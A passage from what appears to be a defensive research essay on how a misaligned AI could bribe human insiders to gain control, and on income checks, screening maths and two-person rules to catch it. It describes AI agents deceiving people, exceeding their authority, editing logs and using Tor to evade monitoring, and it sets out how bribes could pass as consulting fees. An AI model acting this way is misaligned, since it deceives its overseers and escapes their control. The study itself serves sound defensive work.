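The reporting rate depends heavily on whether people recognise the approach as improper. A 10% rate could mean that a fifth of them see something wrong and half of those report it. If the offer is for ordinary consulting, perhaps only one in fifty would see anything wrong, and the rate would fall to 1%. The rate would rise when the client asked for the favour, as it eventually must, but by then it would be asking far fewer people, and they would already have taken its money.

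The chance of a report also depends on whether the people approached act independently of each other. Suppose that half of all workplaces train their staff well and each person there has a 20% chance of reporting an approach, while nobody reports at the other half. The average is still 10%. But if the AI makes all twenty approaches at one workplace chosen at random, the chance of at least one report falls from 88% to 49%. That chance rises again if colleagues talk to each other, because a consulting offer that looks ordinary to one engineer looks odd when three find they have all received it.

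Reporting an offer also may not expose the bribery. USAID's first inquiry into Roderick Watson missed the bribes, and a security office that hears of one peculiar job offer may file the report and do nothing more. If the twenty people work for twenty different employers, no employer sees the pattern.

An AI might also recover from being reported more easily than a human recruiter such as Dickson Yeo, who went to prison. In the AISI incident, after someone publicly challenged the malicious code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity.

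Refusal and reporting are therefore a serious obstacle to an AI that has to ask many people for something plainly improper, but a much smaller one to an AI that needs only one insider and starts by offering a believable job. An AI could probably find experts willing to do paid consulting, since many already do it for clients they barely know. It is much less certain that any of them would then do the favour, and the persuasion experiments do little to settle this.

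### How a fee looks, and what happens when someone asks about it

A consulting fee can look like ordinary income in a bank record, but the disguise can still fail when someone asks what work the insider did for it and for whom.

The bribery cases support the claim that an AI's payments to insiders could resemble ordinary consulting fees. Siemens paid bribes through business consultants for years under its own auditors' oversight, and a bank record does not show what work a payment was for. Approval by software would not make a payment look more unusual, since businesses already let AI agents pay their contractors.

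A fake consulting job is harder to hide when someone asks about the work. Competent reports no longer show that the insider spent any time on it, because a language model can write them easily. But the insider still has to discuss the work with someone who knows the field, and the claimed hours have to fit around a full-time job.

An AI may find it harder than a bribe-paying company to explain who the client is. Sicpa and Telia were real businesses, and the people who arranged even their false contracts could give some account of them. If an AI runs the company, someone who asks about the client might reach an owner who has never heard of the consultant. The owner could honestly reply that the software deals with suppliers, which would be a reason to look further. An AI inside an established firm could answer more easily, because the firm exists and may have a real use for the advice.

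A reviewer can also question the insider. An insider who believes the client is real will name it, and the reviewer can then check whether the client is plausible. One who knows the client is fake has to lie or keep quiet. Charles McGonigal went to prison for concealing a paid relationship from the FBI, although prosecutors never charged him with selling a decision.

All this assumes that somebody questions the payments. Goldman Sachs questioned the Ghanaian payments because it was deciding whether to take part in the deal. Nobody examines an engineer's side job that way unless the employer requires staff to declare outside work and reads the declarations. A thin disguise can therefore last for years, as long as nothing else draws attention to the insider.

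### What remains when no accomplice can confess

If an AI chose the insider, wrote the contract and sent the money, the insider might be the only human who knew about the bribe. There would then be no human accomplices to act as witnesses. The insider would also have less reason to confess, because there would be no accomplice who might confess first and get the lighter sentence.

The insider could still confess, tell a spouse or spend the money too visibly. The bank's records and the company's filings would also remain, but there is little reason to expect them to lead to detection any earlier than they did in the human cases.

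The AI developer's logs have no real equivalent in the older cases. Someone planning a bribe rarely writes out the whole plan, but an AI agent may. METR, an organisation that assesses advanced models for dangerous abilities, found in its *Progress Report* (2026) that the most advanced models relied on reasoning in ordinary language for hard tasks, so monitoring that reasoning was likely to work. Prosecutors may be able to use such records too. Krook cites the New York Times's lawsuit against Microsoft as a precedent for court orders to preserve AI chat logs.

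Logs help only if they exist and someone reads them. A developer has no logs when somebody else runs its model from downloaded weights. Drafting a consulting contract is also an everyday task, so the log may look as innocent as the bank statement unless it includes reasoning that shows the contract's purpose.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) offers the best evidence on how well an AI could keep a scheme hidden. METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and confidential information about how the companies used and monitored them. It wanted to know whether agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that they plausibly could start a small one but could not make it very robust. It also concluded that they could not hide one of significant scale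 from an active company investigation, or keep it running against a high-priority effort to shut it down.

The same models could finish software projects that would take experts days or weeks, at least where progress was easy to verify. They were significantly weaker at stealth, strategic judgment and modelling adversaries, according to METR. A secret bribe depends on these skills, because the payer has to judge who might accept, anticipate what an auditor would ask, and keep a story consistent for months without any test to show whether it is working.

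This counts against the idea that an AI could avoid exposure, but not decisively. Paying one insider is a small operation, closer to the minimal deployment that METR thought possible than to the large one it ruled out. An active investigation also starts with suspicion, which the bribery schemes avoided for a long time. As for motive, METR found that agents routinely deceived people or exceeded their authority to finish hard tasks. Outside artificial scenarios, it knew of none that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power.

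The exercise had its own limits, since companies could withdraw without outsiders knowing and could redact confidential information. METR says it also left out some unflattering claims that it couldn't solidly defend and that weren't particularly relevant to its main assessment.

One experiment shows how much monitoring an AI depends on access to its reasoning. A METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misaligned AI, and disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. But METR judged that the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming. Unlike a person, the models of early 2026 mostly could not plan in private when a task was hard.

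Later evidence is mixed. In October, Rein (2026) judged in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* that AIs were still relatively bad at hiding misconduct from human reviewers, and that recent incidents had left plenty of evidence in logs and reasoning. In an OpenAI case that Rein links to, a monitor flagged an agent within 15 minutes, a person began reviewing its behaviour three minutes later, and the company stopped the run two and a half hours after that. Rein also warns that logs are reliable only if the AI cannot tamper with them.

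AISI discovered its own incident when general network monitoring, which wasn't designed to watch the agents, detected one using Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. Staff ended all the test runs within an hour of the alert, but the misconduct had begun three days earlier. AISI then searched the records of all 122 runs and found 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of them. One agent had left public messages offering to work with other agents, along with accounts that later agents found and used. An AI might therefore have accomplices after all, though investigators could read their logs too.

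On December 2, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several properties that make such monitoring possible were weakening. METR had also expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months, and tentatively planned to repeat its assessment in late 2026. Its spring findings describe the models of that time, and stronger ones have come out since. For now, a serious investigation would probably end an AI's scheme, but the scheme might well continue until one began.

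### How an AI seeking control differs from a company seeking contracts

Losing bidders for a large contract can complain, and one competitor's complaint started the Watson inquiry. An AI might want something that nobody else is competing for, such as an unlocked door or an approval given without proper review. No rival would have reason to complain, and the favour could pass for carelessness. Exposure would therefore be less likely than the bribery cases suggest.

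Insiders may also be less likely to agree because of what they are asked to do. Officials who took bribes for contracts were mostly skewing decisions that were already part of their job. Letting an intruder into a server hall is a clear breach, and an insider who would favour a bidder for money might refuse to do it. Insiders would be even more likely to refuse if they understood what an AI might do next.

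Companies usually paid bribes for business that lasted years, so others had years to notice. If a scheme has a 15% chance of discovery each year, it has a 62% chance of discovery within six years but only a 4% chance within three months. An AI that needed one act from one insider would avoid most of the risk that builds up over time. However, one act may not be enough to gain control of anything important. In Karnofsky's scenario, human allies go on renting servers and holding property for the AI. That would take many people and repeated payments, and each additional person might report it.

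A company also has to keep its bribes below the profit it expects from them. An AI seeking control doesn't have that limit and could spend everything it had on a single favour. It could outbid any company, but a fee far above the market rate can be detected by comparing it with the value of the work.

Punishment would also affect an AI differently from a company. Bribery law relies heavily on penalties that arrive years later, when a company expects to still be there to pay them. Courts cannot convict an AI, and Krook argues that there is no deterrent where nobody is liable. But if a misaligned AI were discovered early, its developer could shut it down or retrain it, whereas Siemens paid its penalties and stayed in business. An AI with long-term goals might therefore avoid a scheme with a substantial risk of early exposure, unless it expected its developer to replace it soon anyway. The insider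 would still face prison, so the law would mainly threaten the one person who could refuse the AI's offer.

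## How to check an insider's outside income

Suppose the data-centre engineer tells her employer that a consulting client paid her $20,000 last year. Her bank record can't show whether the fee was a bribe, so the employer has to ask what work it was for. The Department of Justice publishes warning signs for companies that hire consultants abroad, such as vaguely described services or a consultant whose usual business is something else. Those companies can check their own contracts and ledgers for these signs. The engineer's employer is in a weaker position because it knows her but not the firm that paid her. A warning sign is a reason to look further, though it doesn't prove a violation, as the University of Pennsylvania's *3rd Parties & Risk Mitigation* notes.

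### Six questions about a fee

Once reviewers know who owns the client, they can judge whether it might want something from the engineer's workplace. The contract and invoices should name the client, and an ownership register may name its owner. Investigators with legal powers can also get the bank's know-your-customer file. The owner should be able to explain why the company needed this engineer. An owner who has never heard of her may have let an AI run the company, or an honest manager who often hires consultants. The engineer may not know who owns the client, because freelancers often work through agencies that keep clients' names confidential.

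The reviewer should also ask who introduced the engineer to the client. IACRC's *Red Flag*, part of an online guide for investigators, warns about consultants whom officials recommended or insisted on. With an insider, the reviewer should look for a client that wanted someone in a particular post. The engineer may still have the client's first message, and any mutual acquaintance can say how the client found her. If the message is mostly about her employer and barely mentions cooling, the reviewer should look into it further. But recruiters routinely write to strangers, and they often mention a person's employer because it is their best evidence of expertise.

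The work the engineer delivered is better evidence than the invoice. The reviewer can ask for drafts, notes and the client's questions, then have a cooling specialist discuss the finished report with her. But even if the work was honest, she may have little to show the reviewer, because she gave all her advice by phone or signed a confidentiality agreement.

Ideally, someone independent of both the engineer and the client could confirm the work, such as a contractor who installed the system she recommended. An email from the client is much weaker evidence because its sender may not be a real person, as the agent in the AI Security Institute incident invented several people. Honest consultants may also lack independent confirmation, since a small job may have had no witnesses.

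The market-value test shows whether a fee is too high, and IACRC lists excessive fees, usually a percentage of a contract's value, as a warning sign. The reviewer should also find out how the two sides set the fee. Emails in which they haggle over hours and rates suggest an ordinary sale. A fee the client proposed before anyone had described the work is harder to explain. But an honest engineer may have accepted the first offer, and if she is one of a handful of specialists, there may be no market rate to compare her fee with.

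Finally, the reviewer can compare payment dates with events at the engineer's work. Suppose she approves visitor lists four times a year, and the reviewer counts any payment that arrives within a week after an approval. Those weeks cover 28 days of the year, so a payment on a random date has about an 8% chance of matching. If 4,000 honest workers with similar duties each received one payment on a random date, about 300 would match. Four payments on random dates would all match about once in 29,000 cases. But payment dates are rarely random. If the client pays quarterly and the employer updates its visitor lists quarterly, an honest engineer's payments could match every time.

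Many honest people will fail at least one question. If 10% of honest consultants fail each question, and the failures are independent, 47% will fail at least one of the six, but fewer than 2% will fail three or more. In practice the failures are linked, because a single confidentiality agreement could prevent the engineer from naming the client, showing the report or giving a reference. The reviewer should ask whether several bad answers have the same innocent cause before counting them as separate evidence.

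### Duties to declare outside work and money

An employer can ask these questions only if it learns about the income. Most US federal employees may take a second job, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Outside Employment, "Moonlighting," by Federal Executive Branch Employees* (2012), but many agencies require them to get approval first. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, each agency decides whether to require approval.

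The Consumer Product Safety Commission, one of the stricter agencies, requires staff to get written approval from a supervisor and an ethics official before taking any outside job, paid or unpaid, under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Prior approval for outside employment*. At another agency, the Code of Federal Regulations requires the request to list the employer, duties, hours and pay. A supervisor with those details can ask most of the six questions before the first payment.

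Some outside work is off limits altogether. Federal employees generally may not accept a fee for a lecture or article if the invitation came because of their position rather than their expertise, or if their official work could affect the payer. The Congressional Research Service also describes a rule that bars staff of the Agriculture Department's rural development agency from consulting for anyone whose grant or loan their own office could affect. Rules like these work only if the employee and the ethics official know who the client really is.

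Many federal employees must also disclose their finances. Senior officials file public reports of their income, gifts, debts, property and outside positions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Financial Disclosure in the U.S. Government*. Others file confidential reports because of their duties, such as regulating or auditing outside organisations. The Office of Government Ethics' *Results from the Annual Agency Ethics Program Questionnaire* counted 33,301 public and 407,912 confidential reports due in 2025, and employees filed more than 98% of each kind.

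Reviewers check these reports for conflicts of interest but don't usually investigate them. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Custody of and denial of public access to confidential reports* (2023) gives the reviewing official 60 days to check that a report is complete and that nothing in it appears to break the rules, but the official "need not audit the report". Under an earlier edition, the Code of Federal Regulations (2018), officials had to accept what employees wrote unless there was an obvious omission or ambiguity, or they knew something from another source.

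The confidential reports have two further weaknesses as evidence of bribery. Filers did not have to state how much income they received, according to an archived version of the Office of Government Ethics' *Confidential Financial Disclosure* from 2016, so a reviewer could see that an employee had a client but would have to ask about the fee. Agencies must destroy the reports after six years unless they are needed for an investigation. If a scheme lasted as long as Roderick Watson's, the earliest reports could be gone before anyone looked.

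Even if no one audits an employee's report, it puts their answer on record. Investigators can check that answer later, and a false one can lead to a concealment charge like the one against Charles McGonigal.

Workers with security clearances have separate reporting duties under the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Security Executive Agent Directive 3*, in force since June 2017. Those with access to Top Secret information must report direct involvement in a foreign business, foreign bank accounts, and any unusual gain of $10,000 or more, such as an inheritance. Those with lower clearances must report bankruptcy and overdue debts but not financial gains. Both groups must report attempts to entice them into giving up classified information. The directive does not list ordinary consulting for an American client, so an agency that wants to know about such work has to add its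 own rule, which the directive allows.

All cleared workers must also report colleagues who show "unexplained affluence". ClearanceJobs' *Why You Should Always Self Report an Inheritance* (2020) notes that what looks suspicious depends on salary. A watch that is a reasonable luxury for someone earning $150,000 might raise questions about someone earning much less. The article recommends reporting an inheritance before a colleague wonders about it. It also suggests that colleagues of Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who spied for Moscow, probably noticed signs of wealth and explained them away. Workers need training as well as a duty to report. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Security Executive Agent Directive (SEAD) 3*, a briefing on the rules, says that co-workers in several espionage cases had noticed unusual behaviour but did not know how to report it, or to whom.

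These duties also apply to staff with security clearances at some private firms. The *SEAD3 Reporting Desktop Aid for Cleared Industry*, from the Pentagon's security agency (DCSA), covers those who work for contractors. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Required Reporting for Clearance Holders* covers those at the private nuclear companies the commission licenses.

The United States does not generally require private-sector staff to file disclosure forms like the federal ones or to report a colleague's unexplained wealth. An engineer at a commercial data centre or a researcher at an AI company therefore usually has neither duty without a security clearance. Some regulated industries, such as stockbroking, have their own rules on outside work. A firm can also require prior approval of outside work in its employment contracts, where local employment law allows. Hiding a client would then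 usually be a breach of contract rather than a crime.

### What screening 4,000 workers would find

Suppose an employer has 4,000 workers with outside income, and ten of them take bribes. A first check, perhaps a quick review of their declarations, flags 80% of the bribe-takers and 5% of the honest workers. A second check of the flagged workers, such as an interview about the work, keeps the flag on 70% of the bribe-takers and 10% of the honest workers. All these rates are assumptions.

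| | Bribe-takers | Honest workers | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any check | 10 | 3,990 | – |
| Flags after the first check | 8 | About 200 | Under 4% |
| Flags after the second check | 5.6 on average | About 20 | About 22% |

The first check is right about most people, but more than 96% of those it flags are honest, because honest workers far outnumber bribe-takers. After both checks, about one in five of the people still flagged has taken bribes, which is enough to justify a proper investigation but not to dismiss anyone. The second check also clears some of the guilty, and on average 4.4 of the ten bribe-takers go undetected.

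The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) gives a similar calculation for lie detectors. In its example, 10,000 government employees, ten of them spies, take a test more accurate than the council expected real polygraphs to be. If the examiners set the test to catch eight spies, 1,598 loyal employees also fail. If they set it to produce only 39 false alarms, it catches two spies. The council said its conclusions applied to any test of similar accuracy, so they are relevant to anyone who screens for a rare offence.

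Polygraph examiners also had no more accurate test to use on people who failed, but a reviewer of outside income can ask to see the work and speak to someone who used it. The council saw good theoretical reasons to combine different checks this way but found no serious studies of it. The 22% here is also a calculation rather than a measured result.

The share of final flags that are right depends most on how many workers take bribes. With the same two checks, it would be about 3% if only one of the 4,000 workers took bribes, and about 74% if 100 did. The National Research Council likewise found that the rarity of an offence mattered far more than the accuracy of the test or how strictly examiners set it. Nobody knows how many insiders are bribed, so an employer can't know in advance how far to trust a flag.

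The second check also has to use different evidence from the first. If both rely on the size of the fee, a highly paid honest specialist who failed the first will probably fail the second. If half of the false alarms remain after the second check instead of a tenth, only about 5% of the final flags will be right, hardly better than after the first check alone.

### Requiring two people for a critical act

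An employer can also arrange the work so that one bribed insider can't do much harm. Under a two-person rule, a critical act, such as letting a visitor into the server hall, requires two people who each understand it and can stop it. The US military has long used such a rule for nuclear weapons.

In the screening example, 44% of the bribe-takers escape both checks. If the employer paired workers at random, the chance that a bribe-taker's partner was also taking bribes would be 9 in 3,999, or about 0.2%. That figure overstates the rule's protection, because a payer who knew about the rule would try to bribe two people. Bribing two is still harder than bribing one. If a payer has a one-in-three chance of finding a willing insider before anyone reports the offer, as in one of the earlier examples, it has only a one-in-nine chance of finding two. The two insiders would also have to be on duty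 together, and each could later testify against the other.

The rule also works against an AI that uses threats or persuasion, which may leave no trace in anyone's finances. The employer can apply it without knowing about anyone's side income or accusing anybody.

Requiring a second approval fails if the second person approves without looking. One of Watson's colleagues suggested keeping the old date on a list he had changed, while a separate agency refused most of the contract he had asked for. A second person from another team, with their own source of information, is probably a better safeguard than a close colleague. The second approver should also be human, at least if the worry is a misaligned AI. If software gives the second approval, the AI might influence that software and would then need to bribe only one person.

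Two-person rules are better at preventing acts than leaks. Watson could read the confidential assessment of rival bids as part of his job, and requiring a second signature would not have stopped him from passing on what he remembered. Employers can reduce this risk by letting fewer people see sensitive material, but they can't eliminate it, because someone has to read the material.

The rule takes more staff time the more often the act occurs. If a data centre admits visitors 20 times a day and each admission takes ten minutes, the second person spends a little over three hours a day on it. In an office that makes thousands of routine decisions, a second approval for each would take too much staff time and would soon become a formality. Employers should use the rule first for the few acts that could do serious damage, and rely more on income checks for posts whose work they can't divide.

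### Privacy, cost and lost talent

A list of someone's outside clients can reveal their politics, religion or health. Checks on relatives are even more intrusive, because a spouse never applied for the sensitive job. But an employer that ignores relatives would miss payments like those to Nadine Menendez's consulting company. An employer could reasonably limit the checks to people in critical posts, and ask about clients and work before asking for bank statements. For relatives, it could ask only about income from people or firms with an interest in the insider's job. That would miss clients whose interest is hidden, but the alternative is to examine the finances of every worker's family.

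Disclosure also takes a lot of staff time. More than 7,400 federal employees worked on ethics programmes in 2025, mostly part-time, for the equivalent of 2,186 full-time posts. That is about 200 disclosure reports per full-time post, on top of training and advice, which helps explain why reviewers don't audit the reports. Of the 139 agencies that answered the Office of Government Ethics, 56 said they needed more resources. Agencies made 141 referrals to the Justice Department over possible violations of conflict-of-interest laws. That number is a poor measure of the programme's value because it leaves out conflicts that employees avoided by asking for advice first, and outside work was among the subjects they asked about most.

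The two checks in the screening example would cost much less. If the interview and follow-up take five hours for each of the 208 workers initially flagged, and a full investigation takes 40 hours for each of the 26 who remain, the total is about 2,100 hours, or roughly a year's work for one person. The employer would also need time to review the 4,000 declarations initially.

False alarms may drive away people the employer badly needs. In 1999 the US Department of Energy planned to give polygraph tests to 3,000 employees but cut the number to 800 after some staff at its weapons laboratories objected, according to the Congressional Research Service (2007). The National Research Council warned that screening could lower morale, deter good applicants and make agencies lose essential staff. An AI company that competes for a small number of researchers would have similar reasons to worry, especially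 if its rivals didn't ask about outside work.

Much of that harm depends on what happens after a flag. The council recommended that agencies treat a failed polygraph, if they used the test at all, only as a reason to investigate in detail, not as grounds for action against the employee. The same rule would suit outside income. The engineer should hear the concern, have a chance to respond and keep her job in the meantime. A two-person rule makes this easier, because she can keep working during the review but can't admit a visitor alone.

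Screening may also deter some people from taking bribes, even if it catches few who do. The council thought this likely for polygraphs, but it also warned that too much faith in a test could lead agencies to relax their other precautions. An employer might, for example, drop its two-person rule because everyone had passed an income check.
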